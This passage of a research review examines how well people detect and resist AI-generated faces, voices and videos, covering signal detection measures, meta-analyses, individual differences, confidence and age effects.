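# Who is fooled by synthetic media, and what oversight and provenance schemes assume about the viewer

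## What does it mean to be fooled by synthetic media, and how is it measured?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that resembles something real and could pass as authentic, such as footage of a politician giving a speech he never gave. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) traces the word to a Reddit user who posted such videos in 2017. The best-known techniques start from recordings of real people. Face swapping puts one person's face on another's body, lip-syncing fits a speaker's mouth to new words, and voice cloning imitates a speaker's voice. Newer systems such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 can produce a whole scene from a written description.

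Much of the public response to synthetic media has been to give viewers more information. A label is a notice that content is AI-generated or altered. A provenance mark is a signed record or embedded signal of where a piece of media came from and how it was made. Another safeguard is to have a person check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. All of these leave some judgement to people, who may differ considerably in how easily they are fooled. To assess whether the safeguards allow for those differences, we first need to define what being fooled means.

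### Detection, belief and action

Being fooled by synthetic media can mean failing to notice that a recording is fake, believing what it conveys (for instance, that an official took a bribe), or acting on it by sharing it or sending money. Researchers often use "susceptibility" for any of the three, which is a problem because one can happen without the others. A person may take a cloned voice for a real one but still refuse to transfer money, or may recognize that a video is fake but still come away thinking the official probably took the bribe.

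Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that last case with a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. A warning beforehand told viewers that this particular video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the video agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 (54%) still judged the official guilty and cited the video's content as a reason. In a control group, which watched a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise, 12% did so. In two further experiments, the share among people who knew they had watched a fake was 45% and 50%.

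However, the official was fictional, and some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film, accepting his confession as part of the story even if they thought the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, so the figure of about half may overstate what would happen with a real accusation. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports the same gap between detection and belief in two more experiments, in which a warning made a video seem more fake but only partly reduced its effect on judgements of guilt.

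Belief is also distinct from action. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels lowered people's belief in online content but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it. Fewer studies directly measure outcomes beyond detection. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments, with 20,685 participants, on credibility, emotion and the intention to share. Even the intention to share is a questionnaire answer rather than observed behavior. Most of the commonly quoted percentages about deepfakes concern only detection.

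### How a detection test works

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, ran a fairly typical test in which 2,203 students each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half the faces were photographs and half were made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. The response keys stayed locked for the first three seconds to prevent rushed answers. Many other experiments only ask participants to choose "real" or "fake" and report the percentage of correct answers.

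That percentage runs together two different things: how well a person separates real from fake, and how readily the person says "real" to anything at all. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, pulls them apart. It needs two numbers per person, the share of real items that the person calls real and the share of fakes that the person calls real. From these come sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

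$$d' = z(\text{real items called real}) - z(\text{fakes called real})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{real items called real}) + z(\text{fakes called real})\,]$$

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 40% becomes −0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. Someone who gets 90% right on both kinds has a d′ of about 2.6. A negative c means a lean towards "real", which is a truth bias, and a positive c a lean towards "fake". (Some researchers define c the other way round, so the sign needs checking in every paper.)

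Take two people who sit the same test, half real and half fake.

| | Real items called real | Fakes called real | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Person B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |

A and B are equally accurate, but A accepts 60% of the fakes and B only 40%. A is, if anything, slightly better at telling real from fake, but accepts more fakes because A says "real" more readily. Identifying who gets fooled therefore requires measuring this bias (c) as well as the ability to tell real from fake (d′), and a published accuracy figure gives neither.

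Researchers can misread their own data if they skip this step. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips and concluded that viewers lean towards assuming that a video is AI-made. But their participants called 64% of the real clips real and about 43% of the fakes real, averaged over the three kinds of fake. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.53 and a c of about −0.09, which is a very slight lean towards calling clips real.

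Research on lying has long found a truth bias, in which people tend to judge statements true because they expect others to be honest. This is one reason they separate truth from lies about 54% of the time, a figure from Bond and DePaulo that *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* repeats. The psychologist Timothy Levine distinguishes this active judgement from a "truth-default", in which people passively accept a statement without weighing it. The distinction matters for deepfake tests because a person who has just read the question "real or fake?" is no longer passively accepting what they see.

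### What the question does to the viewer

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) best illustrates how much the results depend on what participants are asked. In one experiment, 302 people judged whether videos of politicians were fabricated, and caught 72% of the deepfakes whose audio came from a text-to-speech system. In another, 200 people saw items from the same set of speeches and answered only an open question about what came to mind. Their comments showed suspicion of 32.4% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. When they heard only the audio, the gap was small, at 13.0% for fakes and 8.6% for real speeches.

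The comparison is between two experiments with different people, and some viewers may have had doubts they did not write down. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a drop from 72% to 32%.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, randomly assigned whether viewers received a warning within a single experiment. Their UK participants watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 34.1% of those who saw only authentic clips reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those whose set included a deepfake. The unwarned viewers therefore showed no sign of having noticed the deepfake. Another group was told in advance that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% of them identified the deepfake and no other clip as fake, and nearly half selected more than one clip. The experiment used one very polished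 deepfake, so the exact numbers will not apply to others.

The proportion of fakes in tests is also artificial. Usually about half the items are fake, which is true of almost nobody's daily viewing. When Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes between 20% and 80%, they detected no change in overall accuracy, but people did better on real speeches and worse on fabricated ones as the share rose.

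A rarity of fakes also changes what a given level of skill is worth. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for automatic detectors, and it holds for people too. If a share π of all items is fake, and a judge flags a share T of the fakes and a share F of the real items, then

$$\text{share of flagged items that are fake} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 1% of the items in a feed are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the real items, only about 48% of the items it flags are fake. For person B above, who flags 60% of fakes and 40% of real items, the figure would be about 1.5%. A and B tied on the balanced test, but in this feed A would classify roughly 80% of all items correctly and B 60%, even though A accepts more of the fakes.

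Other features of laboratory studies have less certain effects. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out that experiments use fixed items and have people judge alone, whereas forum users can discuss what they see. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) adds that most studies record only the judgement on first exposure. Alerting participants probably raises their scores, while depriving them of context and other people's help may lower them, so people could do better or worse in ordinary life than in the laboratory.

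### The averages, old and new

The most cited summary is by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, who pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Medium | Accuracy | Interval | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23 to 83.18 | 8 |
| Video | 57.31% | 47.80 to 66.57 | 26 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12 to 64.64 | 18 |
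| Text | 52.00% | 37.42 to 65.88 | 15 |
| All | 55.54% | 48.87 to 62.10 | 67 |

Diel and colleagues describe performance as at chance, and every interval does include 50%. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the interval for audio is wide enough to fit listeners who are usually wrong or listeners who are usually right. A later meta-analysis of still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covered 36 studies and 13,197 people. It found an average of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance. The overall averages in the two papers differ by only about half a percentage point, although one paper describes performance as at chance and the other as above it.

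Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. That is worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with the 55.54% figure. One possible explanation is a truth bias, since people who tend to answer "real" do well on real items and badly on fakes. Consistent with this, Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on deepfake faces.

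Any such average may not mean much. Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and declined to pool them because the designs and measures varied so much. Samples ranged from 19 to 11,088 people, and some studies showed a single deepfake while others showed a hundred pairs of clips. An average across such varied studies depends heavily on which fakes the researchers happened to choose.

Both meta-analyses are also out of date. Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, and the generators have changed since. Newer output tends to be harder to spot. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, reports that people could tell real faces from those made by older generators more easily than from those made by StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, which are themselves now old.

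*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, posted November 2026) gives a more current figure for video. It tested 973 US adults on silent clips of everyday scenes, with fakes made in Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%, with an average d′ of 0.66. The average c had a magnitude of 0.02, meaning people showed almost no lean toward answering "real" or "fake" on these clips. They correctly identified 63.5% of the human-made videos and 61.5% of the AI-generated ones.

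This does not show that people have improved since 2024. Xue and colleagues chose their 42 clips from a pilot set of 58, partly by difficulty, and a different choice would have changed the score. They also collected the data in November 2025, a year before the paper appeared. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar accuracy in a separate test on footage of crisis events, where 60.3% of judgements on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones were correct. That test used only twenty reviewers, and results varied sharply between generators.

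### Guessing, or being wrong

Average accuracy near 50% can arise because everyone is guessing, or because half the people are right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A person who scores 20% over a long test is picking up differences between real and synthetic items, rather than guessing, but reads them backwards and so has a negative d′.

Some fakes fool people more than others. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reviews evidence of "AI hyperrealism", in which people judge synthetic faces to be more real than photographs, perhaps because they look more average and more familiar. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which viewers detected 71% of the "easy" deepfake videos and 25% of the "very difficult" ones. In Sarfraz and colleagues' test, people recognised 79% of the clips that a system had animated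 from a still image and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 54% on a set of deliberately difficult pictures, some of which were consistently more deceptive than others.

It is harder to establish whether people divide in the same way. In Xue and colleagues' sample, the lowest-scoring quarter classified 45% of the clips correctly and the highest-scoring quarter 82%. The low scorers had expected to get 59% right and the high scorers 64%, so neither group predicted its own accuracy well. Overconfident people were also more willing to share the clips they took for human-made, although this is a correlation and the sharing was hypothetical.

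Chance alone would produce most of the gap between the bottom quarter's 45% and the top quarter's 82%, because each person judged only 18 clips. If all 973 people had had the same ability, the bottom quarter would still have scored a little under 50% and the top quarter somewhere in the high seventies. The actual gap is wider, which suggests some real difference in ability. Separating ability from chance would take longer tests, or a second test of the same people.

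## Do people differ reliably in their ability to spot synthetic media?

Chance alone spreads out people's scores, and the shorter the test, the wider the spread. Suppose that everyone who sits a test has exactly a 65% chance of getting each item right. If the test has n items, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{n}}$$

With 20 items, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. About one in eight of these identical people would score 50% or less and appear to be guessing, and another one in eight would score 80% or more and appear gifted. With 200 items, the standard deviation falls to 3.4 points.

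Pavão's picture test had 20 items, and scores had a standard deviation of 14 points around the average of 54%. Chance would produce about 11 of those points. Variances subtract (standard deviations don't), so what remains is a real spread of 8 or 9 points, which makes up a little over a third of the variance in the scores. Psychologists call that share the reliability of a test:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance due to chance}}{\text{variance of the observed scores}}$$

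A reliability of 0 means that chance produced all the differences between people's scores, and 1 means that it produced none. A more direct way to measure reliability is to test the same people twice and correlate their scores. This test-retest reliability also filters out differences that last only for one session, such as those caused by tiredness.

### A test built to compare people

Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, built the AI Face Test to measure individual differences in this ability. Each of its 75 pairs shows a photograph of a real face beside a face made by the image generator StyleGAN. Participants see each pair for 1.5 seconds, then pick the real face. Since every pair contains exactly one real face, a tendency to answer "real" cannot affect the score.

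The first sample was 250 US adults aged 18 to 45, and 100 of them took the test again a week later. The correlation between their two scores was 0.70. Noise in either sitting pulls such a correlation towards zero, and there is a standard correction for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Chow and colleagues corrected the correlation using the test's internal consistency, which measures how well people's results on different parts of one sitting agree. The internal consistency was about 0.80, and the corrected correlation is 0.88. People who did well on this test therefore tended to do well again, and most of the difference between people's scores was not due to luck.

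Research on lying has found little reliable difference in people's ability to detect it. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, describe a meta-analysis of 247 samples in which Bond and DePaulo estimated the internal consistency of people's ability to tell lies from truth at only 0.13. People differed much more consistently in how readily they believed others. Law and colleagues then had 126 Australian students and 117 German speakers judge speakers of German, and again found no reliable differences in ability. By contrast, some people do seem to be better than others at spotting synthetic faces. Gauthier, in Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, objects to the common message that nobody can tell any more, saying that "what you have is a distribution of people."

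The test favours consistency, though, because Chow and colleagues picked pairs on which success correlated with success on the rest of the test, and the retest used the same pairs. The 0.70 therefore means that people respond to the same faces in much the same way a week later. The retest does not show whether they would keep their rank on a new set of fakes.

The faces also came from an early version of StyleGAN, which Chow and colleagues chose because they expected newer faces to push nearly everyone so close to chance that there would be little left to measure. They don't claim that the results carry over to newer generators. The time limit seems to matter less. When another 51 people had unlimited time, average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 73%, but the pairs that had been hard at 1.5 seconds were still the hard ones.

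### What good detectors are good at

The first sample also took two tests of recognising unfamiliar faces and two of recognising invented, computer-drawn objects. Scores on the AI Face Test correlated weakly with both, at 0.20 for face recognition and 0.22 for object recognition. The two kinds of recognition also correlated with each other, so Chow and colleagues used latent-variable models, which separate what several tests have in common from the noise in each. In their first model, general object recognition predicted performance on the AI Face Test with a standardised coefficient of 0.49, and face recognition did not significantly improve the prediction.

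A second sample of 250 people took a 60-pair version of the test along with measures of intelligence (vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and a paper-folding puzzle). Object recognition again predicted the scores, with a coefficient of 0.43, but intelligence did not. Experience with AI was almost uncorrelated with the scores in the first sample (−0.03).

The result for intelligence looks fairly solid because its simple correlation with the scores was only 0.08, which agrees with the model. The planned model for the second sample did not fit, so Chow and colleagues had to change how it treated the paper-folding puzzle. They left AI experience out of their models, so only its simple correlation is available. The ranking of object recognition above face recognition is less certain. The two latent abilities correlated at 0.81, which makes their contributions hard to separate, and their simple correlations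 with the scores, 0.22 and 0.20, are nearly the same.

Object recognition also leaves most of the ability unexplained, accounting for between 14% and 23% of the variance that was not measurement error. Across both samples, the top tenth of people in object recognition got 66.8% of the pairs right, and the bottom tenth got 55.8%. That gap is large enough to matter, but a test of object recognition would be a poor way to identify people who are easy to fool.

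Gauthier (2026), in the conference poster *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, tested a newer generator. She compared faces made with ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs, using 68 participants in one experiment and 101 in another. Most participants judged the AI faces to be the real ones, yet most were also highly sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of face. Many could tell the two kinds apart but were wrong about which was real. Object recognition ability predicted who identified them correctly.

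This affects what it would mean for the ability to spot fakes to be a stable trait. Someone who has learned that fakes look glitchy will do well against a glitchy generator but may do worse than chance against a polished one, even if their eyesight and attention haven't changed. The webcam photographs made the AI faces' polished look unusually misleading, so this reversal might be smaller with ordinary photographs.

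### People with exceptional face recognition

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) compared 36 super-recognisers, people who score at the very top of standard face recognition tests, with 89 motivated volunteers whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Everyone judged 200 white faces, half of them synthetic. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws beforehand.

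The super-recognisers averaged 57.3% and the controls 50.7% (Dolan, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, 2026). Dunn and colleagues report an effect size of 0.55 (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations), which means that a randomly chosen control would beat a randomly chosen super-recogniser about one time in three. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) also reports substantial overlap between the groups. Some of the best detectors were not super-recognisers, and Dunn suspects there may be a separate talent for spotting AI faces.

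The published figures suggest that the controls were not all guessing, even though they averaged 50.7%. A gap of 6.6 points and an effect size of 0.55 imply a standard deviation of about 12 points within each group, whereas guessing on 200 faces would produce one of 3.5. If the effect size refers to accuracy, as the abstract implies but does not explicitly state, most of the spread was real. In that case, some controls must have scored well above 50% and others well below it, reading the signs backwards as many of Gauthier's participants did.

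Another result from Dunn and colleagues fits this reading. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but pooling the controls' answers did not. Pooling cancels random errors but not shared ones, and the controls shared the mistake of taking older-looking faces for real. The super-recognisers tended to classify a face as synthetic when it looked unusually average, which was a valid clue because the synthetic faces were closer to the average than the real ones.

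Dunn and colleagues also found that detection improved with face recognition ability. This is consistent with the results of Chow and colleagues, who found a positive simple correlation between the two. Chow and colleagues argue that face tests predict detection only because they partly measure object recognition. Dunn and colleagues' results cannot settle whether this is right, because they compared people chosen for their face recognition ability.

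Super-recognisers also do better on faces from StyleGAN3, another generator. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that untrained super-recognisers identified 41% of the fakes, while people with typical abilities identified 31%. Those percentages cover only fakes, so part of the difference could arise because super-recognisers are more willing to answer "fake".

### Do the same people spot fake faces and fake voices?

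If some people have a general ability to spot synthetic media, those who are good at detecting synthetic faces should also be good at detecting synthetic voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* with 172 people aged 18 to 30. Each participant judged 40 faces, half made with Adobe Firefly, and 40 voices, half cloned with ElevenLabs. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds, and each voice played once.

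Participants classified 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly. The correlation between people's sensitivity (d′) on the two tasks was about 0.15, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues take this as evidence against a general ability to spot synthetic media. They add that the correlation would be too small to matter much in practice even if a larger sample made it significant.

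That conclusion depends on how reliable the two tests were, which Ivory and colleagues do not report. The following estimate is this report's own and uses only their published averages and confidence intervals.

| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 11.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Standard deviation from chance alone, 40 items | 7.5 points | 7.9 points |
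| Estimated reliability | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The voice scores are barely more spread out than luck would make them. The paper also reports that 35% of participants scored 50% or lower on voices, close to the roughly 37% expected by luck if every listener had the same 54% chance of judging a voice correctly. On faces, 13% scored that low, whereas luck alone would produce about 3%.

With reliabilities this low, even a perfect link between the two abilities would show up as an observed correlation of only about 0.33 (the square root of 0.57 × 0.19). The observed 0.15 is nearly half of that. Applying the same correction that Chow and colleagues used gives

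$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.19}} \approx 0.45$$

A true correlation of 0.45 would indicate a substantial shared ability. It would be close to the correlation of 0.42 observed between face and object recognition in Chow and colleagues' first sample.

But 0.45 is probably too high, because the chance figures in the table assume that all items are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, luck contributes less, so the reliabilities rise and the corrected correlation falls. If accuracy on individual items had a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate would drop to about 0.37. The AI Face Test shows this bias. The same subtraction gives its 60-pair version a reliability of about 0.61, whereas Chow and colleagues measured more than 0.7. The estimate also combines reliabilities of percentage scores with a correlation between d′ values, which is a slight mismatch.

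The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the bias. Sampling error in the observed correlation alone allows a corrected value anywhere from zero to about 0.9, and the reliability of the voice test could also be close to zero. The data are therefore compatible with both Ivory and colleagues' conclusion and a strong general ability. A longer voice test, with items chosen to separate people as Chow and colleagues chose theirs, would do far more to distinguish between these possibilities than recruiting more participants.

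Ivory and colleagues recommend that expert witnesses testify only about the medium in which they have demonstrated skill, and this advice still holds despite this criticism. Even a true correlation of 0.45 would leave many people who are good with faces and poor with voices. Inferring skill with video from skill with still faces may be no safer, since Ivory and colleagues note that the link with face recognition does not consistently extend to video.

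There is good evidence that people differ in their ability to tell photographs from one older generator's faces, and that this ability is stable for at least a week. Gauthier and Dunn and colleagues provide some evidence that people still differ on newer faces. None of these experiments followed the same people from one generator to the next, so it is unknown whether people who are good at spotting synthetic faces today will still be good at it next year. It is also unknown whether people differ reliably in their ability to spot synthetic voices.

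### Do people know how good they are?

If people who are bad at spotting synthetic media knew when they were likely to be wrong, they could at least protect themselves by checking. Confidence can track accuracy in two ways. A person may be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, or people who are more confident overall may also be more accurate.

Ivory and colleagues measured how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Their statistic can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish the two. It was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. However, the same participants' average confidence on voices was slightly higher when they were right (3.83 out of 5) than when they were wrong (3.74). Since the two voice results point in opposite directions,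 confidence about a voice probably carried almost no information about accuracy.

Participants' confidence was far more consistent between faces and voices than their skill was. Average confidence on one task correlated with average confidence on the other at about 0.81. Participants felt as sure about voices as about faces, even though they did much worse on voices.

According to Dolan, Dunn and colleagues found that only super-recognisers had insight into their own accuracy, while controls were no more accurate when they felt sure. Ivory and colleagues' ordinary participants had some insight into faces, possibly because their task was easier. They got 65.5% of the faces right, while Dunn and colleagues' controls averaged barely above 50%, which leaves little accuracy for confidence to track. Amy Dawel, one of Dunn's co-authors, suggests in ANU's account that people overrate themselves because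 they have played with popular tools such as ChatGPT or DALL·E, whose pictures are less realistic than those of the most advanced face generators.

Studies conflict on whether confident people are better at spotting synthetic media. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Chow and colleagues did not replicate this and found a correlation of only 0.08 between confidence and score. They measured confidence with a single general question, whereas Miller and colleagues collected a rating for every face. The two experiments also used faces from different versions of StyleGAN. Neither result suggests that asking people how good they are at spotting fakes would identify those who most need help.

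## Are older people easier to fool?

People's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, so it would help if age, which is easier to observe, showed who most needs protection. Whether older people are easier to fool depends on what "fooled" means. They tend to be worse than younger people at detecting synthetic faces and voices. In US experiments they are better at judging whether a news headline is true, yet during the 2016 election campaign Americans over 65 shared far more false news on Facebook than younger users did.

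### Detecting synthetic faces

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 between August 2025 and January 2026. Each participant judged 20 portraits, one at a time and without a time limit. Ten were photographs, five came from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. To make the fakes, Kim and Kim had each generator describe a real photograph and then produce a new portrait from its description.

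Average accuracy was 85.2%, but it fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.23 points among people using computers. A 40-year age difference therefore corresponds to a drop of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to spot than Imagen 3's, and accuracy on them fell faster with age. On phones, it fell by 0.76 points per year for ChatGPT-4o and 0.48 for Imagen 3.

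A straight line hides the shape of this decline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the public version of the same data, which has three more participants, by decade of age:

| Age | People | Accuracy | Standard deviation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 10.0 points | 2.33 |
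| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 10.2 points | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 14.2 points | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 17.3 points | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 16.7 points | 0.87 |

People in their 20s and 30s did about equally well, and performance began to decline among those in their 40s. The average response bias (c) was close to zero in every age group, which means the older participants did worse because they were less able to tell real from synthetic, not because they were more inclined to answer "real".

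This limits what suspicion alone can achieve. If both became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the fakes, someone with a d′ of 2.33 would wrongly reject about 15% of the real photographs, and someone with a d′ of 0.87 would wrongly reject about 66%.

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, found something stranger with faces from the older generator StyleGAN2. Their participants were 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89, who each viewed 80 faces while lying in a brain scanner. Half the faces were photographs. Each face appeared for three seconds, after which participants had three more seconds to rate it on an 11-point scale from certainly fake to certainly real. These are the average ratings, measured from the middle of the scale, with positive numbers towards "real":

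| | Photographs | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Older adults | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Both groups rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, but the difference was 0.25 points for younger adults and 1.11 for older adults. Older adults seem to have responded more strongly to whatever makes StyleGAN2 faces look convincing. A general truth bias cannot explain the larger gap, because it would also have raised their ratings of the photographs.

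Washburn and colleagues suggest that the age difference arises because synthetic faces look familiar and older people rely more on familiarity when they make judgements, but the experiment did not test this. The brain scans don't explain the difference either. Activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to signs of untrustworthiness, was lower for fakes than for photographs, but to a similar degree in both age groups.

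### Results that seem to disagree

Nas and de Kleijn (2024), in *Conspiracy thinking and social media use are associated with ability to detect deepfakes*, found no correlation between age and the ability to classify 174 celebrity videos. However, their 130 participants were mostly students at Leiden University, with an average age of 20.0 years and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the sample cannot test the effect of ageing. A null result is expected in such a narrow age range, since Kim and colleagues found hardly any difference even between people in their 20s and people in their 30s.

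The review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes also found no consistent relationship between age and the ability to detect deepfake videos. Washburn and colleagues point out that the studies it covered were not designed to compare age groups and that some included few older adults. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (Doss, Mondschein and colleagues, 2023), older people in a general adult sample and older teachers were less likely to classify a video correctly, but age had no clear effect among school principals.

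The experiment with Tom Cruise clips is harder to reconcile with the rest. Lewis and colleagues found that, among the people they had warned, the chance of picking out the deepfake and no other clip rose by 3.3 percentage points with every ten years of age. The scoring may have contributed to this, because anyone who picked one of the five clips at random had a 20% chance of success, while anyone who picked two or more was certain to fail. If older participants flagged fewer clips, they would have scored better even if they were no better at telling real clips from fake ones.

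### Voices and videos with sound

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, asked 1,276 North Americans to classify images, silent videos, voice recordings and videos with sound as real or synthetic, in a format resembling a news feed. Average accuracy was 51.2%. Older people did worse on all four media, but the age gap was widest for voice recordings and videos with sound. Videos with sound were the medium younger people judged best and older people judged worst.

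Cooke and colleagues speculate that hearing loss is the reason, since it is more common in old age than poor eyesight and less often treated, but they did not measure anyone's hearing. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), research on deepfake detection has largely overlooked hearing ability, although more than 430 million people have disabling hearing loss. Comparing people of the same age with good and poor hearing would show how much of the gap hearing loss explains.

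Another possible reason is that almost nobody could do the visual tasks. Participants averaged 49.4% on images and 50.7% on silent videos, which left almost no room for older people to do worse than younger people. Averages were slightly higher for voice recordings (53.7%) and videos with sound (54.5%). Kim and Kim's results suggest a similar limit when fakes are easy to detect, because age mattered less for the generator whose fakes were easier to detect. The age gap may be widest for fakes that younger people can catch only with some effort. If so, it could narrow as generators improve, because younger people would start to miss those fakes too.

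### Judging headlines

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary false news, not synthetic media. Experiments on news headlines measure belief, since they ask whether a claim is true, not whether a machine produced it. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements. Overall accuracy was about 68%.

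Sultan and colleagues separated people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones from their tendency to answer "true". The table gives their estimates with 95% credible intervals. A positive number in the last column means a lean towards "true", the opposite of the sign convention for c.

| Predictor | Ability to tell true from false | Lean towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
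| Female, compared with male | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.03) |
| More education | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) |
| More analytical thinking | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Analytical thinking combined with political fit | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) |
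| Headline seems familiar | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.30) | 1.03 (0.67 to 1.34) |

Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were also more sceptical. Education made no clear difference to this ability, though more educated people were slightly more likely to answer "true". Analytical thinking, measured with a short reasoning test, had a large positive effect on ability, but people who scored highly on the test were also slightly more swayed by whether a headline fitted their politics. Familiarity with a headline had the largest effect on the tendency to answer "true", but only six of the experiments measured it, so that estimate comes from a separate model.

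"Older" covers a wide range of ages here. *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, gives the age groups as 18 to 31, 32 to 47 and 48 to 88. The average participant was 41, so the results are better evidence about people in their 50s than about people in their 80s.

The pattern also varies between countries. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* reports that older people were less susceptible to false claims about the disease in Ireland, Spain, the UK and the US, but more susceptible in Mexico. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a 2026 review, found no demographic profile that consistently indicated susceptibility.

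### Sharing false news

The best-known evidence that older people are vulnerable comes from a 2019 study by Guess and colleagues, who analysed what Americans shared on Facebook during the 2016 presidential campaign. *A systematic review on fake news research through the lens of news creation and consumption* reports that users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as users aged 18 to 29, and about 2.3 times as many as those aged 45 to 65. The difference remained after Guess and colleagues controlled for education, ideology and, according to Nas and de Kleijn, overall posting activity.

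*Who shares fake news on social media?* reports, however, that only about 8.5% of Guess and colleagues' respondents shared any misinformation. The high average among people over 65 therefore probably reflects a minority who shared a lot rather than typical behaviour at that age.

Better judgement and more sharing can coexist because the number of false articles a person shares depends on two things:

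$$\text{false articles shared} = \text{false articles seen} \times \text{share of them passed on}$$

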